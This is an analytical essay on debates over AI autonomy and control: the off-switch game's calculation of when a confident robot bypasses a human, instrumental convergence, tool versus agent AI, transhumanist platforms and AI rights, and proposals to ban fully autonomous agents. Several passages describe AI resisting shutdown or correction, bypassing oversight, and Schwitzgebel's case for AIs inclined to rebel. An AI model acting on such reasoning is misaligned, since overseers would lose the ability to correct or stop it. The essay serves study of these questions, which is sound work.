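Gallow first argues that resources could be useful to an agent that had them without it being rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars would help him achieve his own ends, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

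Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each act over the other. Reversing all of an agent's desires reverses its preference between the acts, so if opposite desires are equally likely, the agent is equally likely to choose either act in a single choice between them. In that case, random desires give no reason to expect the agent to choose survival over destruction.

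A bias can appear when one choice leads to others. If an agent can carry out any of ten plans if it survives, and none if it shuts down, then more of its available plans begin with surviving. Gallow finds biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that leave less to chance. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A plan to seize power might give the agent more choices but also leave more to chance, and in an online discussion of his draft Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

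Defenders of Bostrom can reply that nobody picks an agent's desires at random. Companies want agents that complete long and difficult projects, such as growing a business, and money, computing power and continued operation help with those. This is a good reply, but it narrows the thesis from almost all goals to the goals that developers are likely to give their agents. Developers also try to give agents goals that count against theft and deception. Turner and colleagues make a similar point and add that a good reward function may be hard to specify. The danger from instrumental convergence would then depend largely on how well training works. That is a question for experiments, and Gallow also calls for more empirical work.

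Other philosophers have attacked the claim about preserving goals, which Gallow partly accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because it then no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve. One reply, in an online discussion, is that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present preferences, roughly as people do. A mother who learns that a pill would make her stop caring about her children has a reason to refuse it today, even if she would not mind afterwards. This reply works for agents of that kind, but it relies on a prediction about what developers will build, because rationality alone would not make an agent protect its goals.

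### The off-switch game

If some agents have a reason to protect themselves from shutdown, designers might try to build agents that have a reason to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed building a robot that serves a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is.

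Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth the following:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Shutting down:** 0.
- **Deferring to a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

The robot does best by deferring to the person, because her decision depends on information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The result depends on her decision tracking the value of the action. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to leave it working.

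But people make mistakes, so let e be the probability that she decides wrongly. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. This is better than shutting down if e is below about 43%, so an uncertain robot should consult a person even if her judgment is poor.

A more confident robot has much less reason to defer. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to +10 and 0.05 to −20, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Deferring is therefore better only if e is below about 9.5%. The table extends the calculation to higher confidence. Shutting down is worth 0 in every row.

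| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | No error rate |

The last row matches the paper's result that a robot certain of the person's preferences has a reason to defer to her only if she never makes a mistake.

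The confident robot ignores the person because it estimates that this serves her better, not because it is hostile, and sometimes its estimate would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to an adult whenever the robot is confident enough and she is unreliable enough. A superintelligent agent might be very confident, often with good reason, while the people overseeing it would make more mistakes because they could barely follow its plans. The agents that people would most want to control are therefore likely to have the least incentive to defer.

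The robot's confidence may also be mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the probabilities as the robot's subjective beliefs. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 0.95 chance of being good when the true chance is 0.6, and the person errs 15% of the time. The robot values deferring at about 7.9 and acting at 8.5, so it acts. Under the true probability, acting is worth −2 on average and deferring is worth 3.9.

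A single error rate for every decision is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under one setting of their formula, the person would wrongly stop the +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allow the −20 action only about 2% of the time. The robot with 0.95 confidence would still bypass her, because deferring to her would be worth slightly less than 8.4, while acting without her would be worth 8.5. On average, her unnecessary vetoes would lose more value than she would save by stopping 98% of the bad actions.

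Designers cannot solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot produces less value for its user when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company could therefore make its product perform worse by making it more willing to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models how the robot learns the person's preferences, also finds that when the person has limited rationality, the robot will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

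The game is also limited because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only by watching what she does with the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn her preferences from that source, and then decide for itself. Supporters of human control therefore have a reason to restrict what an agent can do, rather than rely only on its incentive to defer.

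### Tools, services and a nanny

These arguments are all about agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone needed to build one. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) criticised the institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligent agents, for neglecting tool AI.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. A much more general tool could likewise calculate which action best serves a stated aim, then explain the action and its likely results to a person. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought such a tool might be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

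Most of Omohundro's argument does not apply to this design, because a tool does not act to bring about a goal. The design is weakest in its reliance on the tool to explain its plans. A driver can check a route on a map, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and side effects, and the tool has to select which to report. A person who approves a plan without understanding it is in much the same position as Vinge's captors acting on their prisoner's advice.

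Eric Drexler, whose proposal to confine machines Vinge had criticised, suggested a broader alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that AI development already depends on many specialised systems and expected developers to automate more and more of the work. The result could be what he called comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that could together perform any task, including developing new services. No single agent with its own long-term goals would have to run the collection. To build a bridge, for example, one service might propose designs and others check them for flaws. People would choose a design, and other services would manage the construction. Each service would have a limited task, time and resources.

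Unlike Karnofsky's tool, Drexler's services can act in the world, so the design depends on keeping each task narrow. The design also changes Good's picture of an intelligence explosion, since AI could improve rapidly across a whole industry without any machine redesigning itself. Together, the services might outperform people at everything even if no single service did, so a ban that defines superintelligence by performance would need to specify whether it covers such a collection. Drexler accepted that people could use advanced services to build a dangerous agent. He argued that they would not need one to get the benefits, but this is weaker protection than making such an agent impossible to build.

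Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist and AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "AGI", described a global "AI nanny" in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The AI would watch the world through a global surveillance system, control many robots, and prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission. It would also work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its programming would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel offered the idea for discussion and did not firmly endorse it.

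The nanny would delay superintelligence by giving a machine almost complete autonomy, so the two proposals for restraining AI conflict over whether to build it. Someone who cares only about the delay could support it, but someone who wants people to stay in control should regard it as one of the worst machines anyone could build. It would also bring the surveillance and oppressive enforcement that More had expected from relinquishment.

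The nanny might not be limited, either. Goertzel suggested that it might be as far above people as people are above apes, which many would already call superintelligent. The inhibition against changing its goals is a safeguard only if the goals are right from the start. If the programmers made a mistake, the nanny would resist correction in the way Omohundro warned about, and it would also control an army of robots. With Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, people would keep the power to decide but might not understand what they were deciding.

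### Branwen on why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, argued for an economic and a technical reason that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer.

Tools are at an economic disadvantage because they have to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. A trading program that has to wait for approval will lose to one that buys and sells within a thousandth of a second. In many other businesses, a company that removes the person can serve more customers at lower cost, and its competitors then have to do the same.

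The technical reason is that systems can learn and solve problems better if they choose what to do next. Suppose a system has to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 doses, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. If the system chooses which doses to test, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in about ten tests, whereas it would probably need hundreds if the doses were picked at random. Branwen applied the same idea to choosing training data, designing experiments and deciding how much computation to spend on a problem.

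The technical argument only partly supports autonomy, because a system could choose its own training examples and decide how long to think about a question while doing nothing in the world except answer. The advantage is harder to separate from autonomy when learning requires real experiments, as with the drug, though a person could approve each test. The economic argument is strong wherever speed matters, but weaker for work such as planning a bridge, where approval takes a small part of the total time. A rule requiring every company to get human approval would also remove much of the competitive advantage. Drexler's services would face the same pressure, because customers would often pay for longer tasks with fewer interruptions.

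By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents that browse the web, write and run code, and work for long periods without approval, so Branwen was largely right about where the market would go. He did not show that useful tools are impossible. Interest in tool AI has continued, including in Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic AI and in the debate after agents exceeded their limits in 2026.

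## 2014 to 2025: what transhumanist parties and candidates said about AI

The journalist Zoltan Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party in the United States on 7 October 2014 and ran as its candidate for president in 2016. He was not on the ballot in any state and received 95 write-in votes. In July 2018 the party reached 1,000 members, of whom 704 could vote in American elections, an average of about 14 per state. Neither of its later nominees, Charlie Kam in 2020 and Tom Ross in 2024, got onto a state ballot, and the party has no seats in Congress or any state legislature.

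The platforms are better evidence of what organised transhumanists were willing to put in writing about AI than of public opinion, which numbers this small reflect poorly. This is especially true from 2017, when the party's members began voting on its planks.

### Istvan's platform, 2014 to 2016

Istvan's platform had 20 short points. Point 3 called for stronger government policies against existential risk and listed AI first among the dangers, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. Point 1 would have laid the groundwork for giving rights to "conscious robots and cyborgs". These aims are compatible, because a government can protect people from dangerous AIs and still give rights to conscious ones. But the platform included no specific measure to control AI, such as licensing developers or requiring human approval for certain decisions.

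In point 12, Istvan predicted that robots and software would eliminate most jobs within 30 years; in point 5, he gave a figure of 25 years. He treated automation as a problem of income, and proposed a universal basic income, paid regularly to every American, and the gradual abolition of individual taxes. A limit on AI autonomy would have slowed the change he was planning for, because each approval required from a person is work that a machine can't take over.

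Istvan had a more specific idea about AI risk in an essay that *Zoltan Istvan*, Vice magazine's page of his articles, lists as "We Must Destroy Nukes Before an Artificial Intelligence Learns to Use Them". This approach would take a weapon away from a dangerous AI but leave the AI itself unrestricted. Destroying warheads would also protect people from each other, and nobody would have to settle how dangerous AI is first. But an AI capable of taking over nuclear missiles could probably find other ways to do harm, such as engineering germs or attacking the power grid, which governments can't abolish as they could nuclear weapons.

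Istvan also discussed robot presidents during the campaign, in a March 2016 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and IEEE Spectrum's *AI for President* (2016) took its title from the same theme. Most of the platform that IEEE Spectrum describes concerned the human body. It included gene editing, life extension and morphological freedom, the right to do anything to one's own body that doesn't harm others.

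### British and American manifestos

British transhumanists founded their own party in January 2015, and that October its leader, Amon Twyman, published a statement distancing it from Istvan's campaign. The fullest British statement on technology that year was the manifesto of Transpolitica, a think tank led by the futurist David Wood. Transpolitica predicted that technology could transform lives more in the next ten years than in any earlier decade. It listed AI alongside technologies such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and renewable energy, and expected them to bring both "exceptional benefits" and "tremendous risk".

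In 2015 Wood took the danger seriously, but the manifesto's first demand was for projects that would take "full advantage" of accelerating technology, so his position matched neither the Terrans' nor the Cosmists'. A sensible rule for solar panels would be a poor one for a machine that can outthink its makers, so it is hard to derive a policy on superintelligence from the manifesto's list of demands.

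Wood later argued in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that views within transhumanism and related movements vary so much that a member's opinion on one subject is a poor guide to their opinions on others. The history of the dispute over AI supports him, since Max More, Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel all favoured enhancing people but proposed quite different ways of handling powerful machines. Wood also said that, in his experience, abstract concerns about the distant future do not guide the daily decisions of people building technology in Silicon Valley. If he is right, the policies of a party with a thousand members are unlikely to have guided those decisions either.

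A separate American group, the Transhuman National Committee, based its 2016 platform on the *Transhumanist Declaration*, which expresses concern about extinction and caution about prohibitions. The version published by Humanity+ says the reduction of existential risks should be "heavily funded", which goes beyond Istvan's call for awareness and policies. It also asks policymakers to respect "autonomy", meaning people's freedom to run their own lives rather than machines' ability to act alone.

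Istvan stepped down as chairman of the Transhumanist Party after the 2016 election. His successor, Gennady Stolyarov II, reorganised it, and in 2017 the members adopted 82 planks in six electronic votes. The new constitution has three core ideals that members cannot change. A party website lists them as life extension, a culture based on reason and science, and the use of science, technology and "rational discourse" to reduce existential risks to the human species. The third ideal does not mention AI, and is compatible with either banning superintelligence or building one to protect people from asteroids.

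### The Nevada party's planks

Stolyarov also heads the party's Nevada affiliate, the Nevada Transhumanist Party, which registered with the state on 31 August 2015. The affiliate's *Constitution and Bylaws* covers AI in much more detail than Istvan's platform did. The table lists the planks most directly relevant to AI.

| Plank | Year | What the party supports or opposes | Effect on AI autonomy |
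|---|---|---|---|
| XVII | 2015 | Supports technologies that could improve human life, including AI, robotics and autonomous vehicles | Encourages it in vehicles |
| XXVIII | 2015 | Supports the great majority of technologies but opposes harmful uses of a minority, such as nuclear weapons and mass surveillance | None, since AI is not among the examples |
| XXXVI | 2018 | Encourages "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks | None stated |
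| LII | 2018 | Wants an automated system, such as an AI, to redraw voting districts | Increases it |
| LX | 2020 | Opposes weapons that can kill or injure without an explicit human command in each instance | Forbids it in weapons |

No platform or candidate's statement described here rules out fully autonomous AI altogether. Plank LX comes closest, but it applies only to weapons.

Within that field, plank LX is strict. The person who gives the command must be "closely familiar with the circumstances", and pressing a button is not enough. Suppose a targeting program proposes 200 targets an hour and an officer approves each one. The officer has 18 seconds per target, which is too little time to become closely familiar with the circumstances. The system would fail the party's test even though a human gives every command.

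The plank also applies to weapons of any sophistication. It covers simple drones and, read literally, landmines, which kill whoever steps on them without anybody giving a command at that moment. Such a strict rule would slow some defenses. A ship's automatic gun that might hit a crewed aircraft would have to wait for an officer before firing, even at an incoming missile that leaves only seconds to react.

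Plank LX's requirement of a command for each action would be hard to extend to civilian life, even though a program that controls a power grid or a hospital's ventilators can also kill people. The party supports autonomous vehicles, for example, and a self-driving car that detects a child running into the road has to brake at once. Waiting for a person's decision would kill the child. A workable general limit on autonomy would need to rely on something else, such as strict bounds on what the system may do and a reliable way to stop it.

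In Plank LII, by contrast, the party sees human control as the problem. Politicians who draw voting districts can favor their own party. A program would not have that motive, but somebody still has to tell it how to weigh equal populations, compact shapes and keeping towns together, and different weights produce different winners. If politicians could try several settings and pick the map they liked best, they would be back in control. The proposal works best if the legislature fixes a public formula in advance, so that the program is closer to a calculator than to an agent, and if anyone can rerun it to check the map.

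The party is also less opposed to relinquishment than its general enthusiasm suggests. Plank III supports "maximum individual liberty" to innovate, yet plank XXVIII opposes engineering new pathogens that laboratories might be unable to contain, and plank LX opposes even the development of autonomous weapons. The objection to pathogens is precautionary, since it applies before any pathogen has escaped. A supporter of a superintelligence ban could make the same argument to the party, because a superintelligent agent that can copy itself might also escape containment. A member could answer that a new pathogen offers few benefits, whereas AI might cure diseases. That is a fair answer, but it requires weighing AI's benefits against its risks instead of supporting AI simply because it is a technology.

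In Plank XXXVI, the Nevada party holds that the strongest safeguards against existential risk come from developing protective technologies, which was also Kurzweil's answer to Bill Joy. The plank refers to risks to "sentient life", whereas the national party's core ideal refers to risks to the human species. If sentient artificial minds replaced people, sentient life would survive but humanity would not, so a Cosmist could accept the Nevada wording more easily than the national one.

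In plank XIX, the party opposes all mass surveillance, which limits how anyone could enforce a ban. This rules out Goertzel's AI nanny, which would watch the whole world, but it may not rule out inspecting a few companies that own enormous data centres, since that does not require watching private individuals. A transhumanist who accepts all of these planks could therefore support a ban as long as only large organisations can build superintelligence.

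### The Bill of Rights and permanent control

The harder conflict within transhumanist politics is over what people would owe the machines. Istvan took a six-article Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol on 14 December 2015. Article 1 entitles "sentient artificial intelligences", along with human beings and cyborgs, to end involuntary suffering, improve themselves and live indefinitely. Article 3 lets them do what they like with their own physical attributes or intelligence if it hurts nobody else. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, the sociologist Steve Fuller (2016) traced this outlook to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought that humans, animals and machines could be understood in the same terms.

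These rights closely match what Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom expected almost any capable agent to seek as a means to its goals. An AI with a right to an indefinite lifespan could legally object to being switched off. An AI with a right to alter its own intelligence could legally object to being stopped from rewriting itself, and could keep rewriting itself until it was superintelligent, provided it hurt nobody in the process. Istvan's Bill would thus legally protect the tendencies that Omohundro wanted designers to counteract.

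Article 4, by contrast, requires humans and sentient AIs to take every reasonable precaution against existential risks, including "rogue artificial intelligence". A rule that people must approve each change an AI makes to itself could well count as a reasonable precaution. But none of the six articles settles whether a precaution or a right takes priority when the two conflict.

Party members have since revised the Bill by electronic vote. Version 3.0, from December 2018, has 43 articles and covers "digital intelligences". It distinguishes seven levels of sentience and grants rights to entities at the fifth level and above. An entity at the fifth level is "lucid", meaning that it is aware of its own awareness.

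There is no agreed test for self-awareness. A language model has learned from millions of passages in which people describe their inner lives, so it could produce a convincing report of self-awareness whether or not it had any. Self-awareness also has no fixed connection with intelligence. A superintelligent system might have no awareness at all and so get no rights under the Bill, while a much weaker system might qualify.

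If a system clearly did reach the fifth level, could people keep it under permanent control? The law allows control over people who have rights, but normally for a limited period or for a reason that applies to that person. Quarantine ends when the patient is no longer infectious, parents lose their authority when the child grows up, and prisoners have a conviction and usually a release date. A rule that AI must never be fully autonomous would apply to every AI for as long as it existed, whatever it had done.

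*We may lose the exceptionalism of biological life*, published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes one contributor's prediction that people will accept AGIs as "full members of humanity". On that view, Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibits slavery and servitude, would protect AGIs. An AGI that had to work under supervision forever, without pay or the option to leave, would then be a slave.

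A defender of permanent control can answer that no quarantined patient can outthink every doctor in the hospital. If nobody can ever verify that a lucid superintelligence is harmless, the reason for confining it will always remain. This is a serious reply, because rights do not normally entitle anyone to expose all of humanity to a lethal risk. But because the reply depends on the danger, it doesn't justify permanent control over a lucid system that is no more dangerous than an ordinary person.

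The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects permanent obedience more directly. In *Humanlike*, his book in defence of AI rights, he argues that developers should give an artificial entity with humanlike moral standing the ability and inclination to rebel if people mistreat it. This is close to the opposite of the off-switch game, whose designers wanted a robot with a reason to let people stop it. Schwitzgebel's view also applies to a machine that is happy to serve. Engineers might try to avoid the moral problem by building a lucid AI that wants only to obey, but it would then put up with any mistreatment, which is what he wants to prevent. The proposal is alarming for safety because an AI could wrongly believe that people were mistreating it, or could claim mistreatment as an excuse to rebel.

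Schwitzgebel also suggests avoiding much of the conflict by creating as few systems as possible whose moral standing is open to reasonable dispute. This supports a ban on superintelligence more than it supports permanent control, because declining to build a superintelligent being wrongs nobody, while permanent control means holding a being that already exists. A transhumanist who takes the Bill of Rights seriously should therefore find the ban easier to accept than a rule that AI must never be autonomous. The ban leaves open what to do about weaker systems that turn out to be lucid.

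Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest another way to soften the conflict. They think that some digital minds might have moral or political status, but that existing human norms would not always suit them. For example, if every lucid program had a vote, a program could gain a million votes by copying itself a million times before an election. So a state might protect such a program from cruelty without letting it vote or copy itself freely. Some restrictions would be compatible with respect for the program's interests because they respond to a real difference between it and a person, but indefinite confinement is harder to defend on that ground.

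### Could rights make AI safer?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AGIs rights would reduce the danger to humans rather than add to it. They want the law to give AGIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and make enforceable contracts. They reason that trade creates enormous value over time and violence destroys it, so an AGI that can trade has something to lose from a conflict.

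Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking control by force would be worth 100 to an AI, that it has a 30% chance of success, and that failure is worth nothing because people would shut it down. An attempt is worth 30 to the AI. That is better than obeying if it owns nothing and gains nothing from obedience, but worse if it can sell its work peacefully and keep earnings worth 40. Without rights, it could not count on keeping those earnings, since its owner could take them at any time.

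In the same example, if the AI's chance of success rises to 60%, an attempt is worth 60 and the earnings no longer outweigh it. A superintelligent agent would probably have a better chance than a weaker one, and might also need less of what people have to sell. Property rights would also let it legally accumulate money and computing power, which instrumental convergence predicts it would want. The argument is therefore most convincing for AIs of roughly human ability and least convincing for superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are no panacea and consider adding legal duties that apply directly to AGIs.

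Tom Ross campaigned for AI rights in the 2024 presidential race. He had won the party's electronic primary in May 2023 with 62% of the vote, and the party expressly supports rights for AGIs that are sentient or lucid. Early in the campaign, he appointed an AI as his campaign manager to demonstrate a commitment to governing AI well. How much autonomy it had is unclear from the title. It would have had very little if it only drafted speeches for Ross to approve, but a good deal if it booked venues and answered journalists without asking him. The party's principles could also have placed demands on the campaign itself, since a lucid AI manager would have had a claim to be allowed to resign.

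### Istvan's change of mind and Goertzel's answer

Istvan had enthusiastically supported robot rights. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by a Hong Kong company. Istvan's *Becoming Transhuman* (Cato Unbound, 2018) called this a publicity stunt but applauded it for making people think about the issue. It also reported that some experts thought Sophia's intelligence might keep growing rapidly. The editors' introduction to the series, *About this Issue*, was more guarded, noting that true human-like AI did not yet exist and that giving citizenship to a female-looking robot raised awkward questions about the legal status of women in Saudi Arabia. A year later, in Quartz's *Do transhumanists need their own bill of rights*, Istvan wrote that the people he met were now asking when, rather than whether, the world would need a futurist bill of rights.

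In 2018 Istvan wrote about robots mainly as possible citizens, but in a later Newsweek essay, *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*, he wrote about them as a possible threat. He argued that the most important reason to give robots rights was humanity's own security. He recommended rights, kindness and support for machines whose intelligence begins to rival ours, as a "hopeful wager" that a dangerously powerful superintelligence might then spare us.

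The wager assumes that a superintelligence would care how people had treated it or its predecessors, which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect. Salib and Goldstein's case for rights is stronger here because it relies on what the machine would gain from future trade, not on gratitude. The wager is also risky, because if a machine has legal protection against being switched off, people may need a court's permission to stop it and might not have time to get that permission.

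The conservative Discovery Institute replied to the essay on its *Zoltan Istvan* page, where it introduced Istvan as a candidate for governor of California and argued that robots should have no rights. It based its objection on human exceptionalism, the belief that human beings have a unique moral status. Transhumanists can hardly accept that premise, because they want to change what human beings are and extend moral concern beyond them.

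Istvan eventually turned against building AGI. His reasoning about the wager had already suggested this conclusion. For anyone who believes that a future superintelligence may be dangerously powerful, and that treating it well is only a hopeful bet, the obvious alternative is not to build it. He could oppose AGI and keep the rest of his programme, since gene editing, life extension and morphological freedom do not require a superintelligence. But he would lose the help that such a machine might give in defeating ageing.

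This put Istvan on the opposite side from Ben Goertzel, who wants AGI sooner. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a record of his debate with Goertzel, Shapira describes Goertzel's position as "decentralized acceleration" and explores why Goertzel is so optimistic that superintelligence will benefit humanity. Decentralised development would spread AGI across many computers and participants, so that no single company or government owned it. The title of Faggella's interview with Goertzel, *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*, shows that he is also sceptical of legal restraints.

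Goertzel and Istvan thus seem to have moved in opposite directions. In 2012 Goertzel discussed an AI nanny, a central controller that would have delayed superintelligence. His later proposal includes neither a delay nor a central controller.

Decentralisation is a good answer to the fear that one company or dictator will use AGI to dominate everyone else, but a much weaker answer to the fear that the AGI itself will resist control. If a company's system starts to behave dangerously, the company can at least try to shut down its data centre. If the same system runs on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, nobody has the authority or the means to stop it. Goertzel's supporters might hope that many independent AGIs would keep a dangerous one in check. That could work if most of them were benign and none was far ahead of the others, but not if most shared a flaw from training or one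 improved much faster than the rest.

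## 2025 to 2026: AI researchers argue against fully autonomous agents

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents, argued that developers should rule out full autonomy for every kind of AI. No transhumanist platform had done so. Their case rested on worries about the kind of agents that companies were already selling, rather than on superintelligence. They argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control.

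### Five levels and fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. A "simple processor" produces output, and ordinary code determines what happens next. A "router" chooses between paths that developers have defined. A tool-calling system picks a function, such as a flight search, and supplies its inputs. A multi-step agent decides after each action whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

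They judge how benefits and risks change along this scale for 14 values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. They find that risk rises for most of these values. An agent with access to someone's phone calls and social media can leak more information than a chatbot can. An agent that can use a bank account to do the shopping could also empty the account. Steps that look harmless one at a time may combine into something harmful, and an agent that clicks and types as a person would may not set off any alarms.

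They also concede that agents could have benefits. Robots could defuse bombs or work in hazardous factories. Accurate agents would save more time as they took on more kinds of tasks. Agents that can look beyond the sources their developers chose may give more relevant answers.

Mitchell and colleagues based these judgements on earlier research and companies' marketing, and did not count how often agents at each level fail. Some of their claims about the top level are too strong. They call a fully autonomous agent's behaviour entirely unpredictable and its biases impossible to detect or correct, but an agent that writes its own code can still leave a complete record for others to study.

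### Does rising risk justify a ban at the top?

Rising risk alone does not justify banning the top level. The risk of a fatal crash rises with a car's speed, but to choose between a limit of 50 and 150 kilometres an hour, a government also has to know what drivers gain by going faster. As a hypothetical example, if the harm at the five levels were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the benefit 3, 6, 9, 12 and 13, only the top level would do more harm than good. If the top level's benefit were 20, no level would do more harm than good, even though the harm would still double at every step.

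The argument therefore needs a premise about benefits, and Mitchell and colleagues claim that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". In an appendix, they say that fully autonomous agents can completely automate complex processes, which sounds like a benefit, but they also say that multi-step agents can manage entire workflows without intervention. If that is right, moving from a multi-step agent to full autonomy adds little. The premise looks weakest for programming, where much of an agent's value comes from writing code and running it to see whether it works.

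Mitchell and colleagues also give a reason to expect risk to jump at the highest level of autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can limit the damage, for example by blocking communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee, even if it has no harmful goal.

This is a better argument for a line than rising risk, but the line depends on a single ability. A program that writes code on a test computer with no network connection and nothing valuable on it can do little harm, while a multi-step agent with a fixed set of tools can do a lot if one of the tools makes payments. When Mitchell and colleagues discuss security, they describe full autonomy as the ability to create and run new code. The program on the test computer meets that description, but it would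 not if the agent also had to be able to get past the limits its developers set. A ban with this extra condition is easier to defend because it would allow useful coding agents as long as their containment works.

Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This check worked because people had a separate source of information about the supposed missiles. Those computers had not written their own code, so the example supports human control over irreversible decisions at every level of autonomy.

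Mitchell and colleagues extend their position to AGI. They acknowledge that some writers expect AGI to be fully autonomous by nature, which would make building it incompatible with that position. They answer that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

### The same trip on two scales

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user rather than by what the software controls. The table shows how an agent might book a trip at each level of the two scales.

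| Level | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple processor: turns an airline's web page into a tidy list of flights | Operator: the traveller plans and searches, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Router: decides whether a request goes to the flight search or the hotel search | Collaborator: the agent looks for flights while the traveller looks for hotels, and the traveller can take over at any time |
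| 3 | Tool call: picks the flight search and fills in the dates and airports | Consultant: the agent plans the trip and asks about preferences, and the traveller can comment but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Multi-step agent: searches, compares, searches again and books, using tools that developers supplied | Approver: the agent chooses everything and asks only for a password or for confirmation of the payment |
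| 5 | Fully autonomous agent: writes and runs a new program to collect fares from sites its developers never connected | Observer: the agent books the whole trip, and the traveller can only read a log or press an emergency off-switch |

The levels of the two scales do not match. An agent might write its own program to collect fares but stop before paying. It would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but at level 4 of Feng and colleagues', because the traveller still approves the purchase. Another agent might use only six tools that its developers supplied but buy the tickets without asking. It would be at level 4 of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and level 5 of Feng and colleagues'. A ban on the top level of either scale would therefore allow an agent that a ban on the top level of the other would forbid. The first agent poses more risk of software escaping its limits, and the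 second poses more risk of unwanted purchases.

Neither top level guarantees full autonomy in the strict sense, where nobody can reliably stop the system. Feng and colleagues leave the observer an off-switch. But even a perfect off-switch is little use to a traveller who reads the log an hour after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. Control over an agent also depends on how quickly it acts and whether anyone can undo the result.

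### How much a reviewer helps

If errors are independent, an agent that makes a harmful error in only 1% of its steps has about a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. The chance of making none is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%.

If a person reviews every step and stops 90% of the errors before they do harm, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps falls to about 10%. If the reviewer stops only half the errors, that chance is about 39%. The table extends the calculation to better reviewers and longer tasks.

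| Share of errors the reviewer stops | At least one harmful error in 100 steps | At least one harmful error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | More than 99% |
| 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

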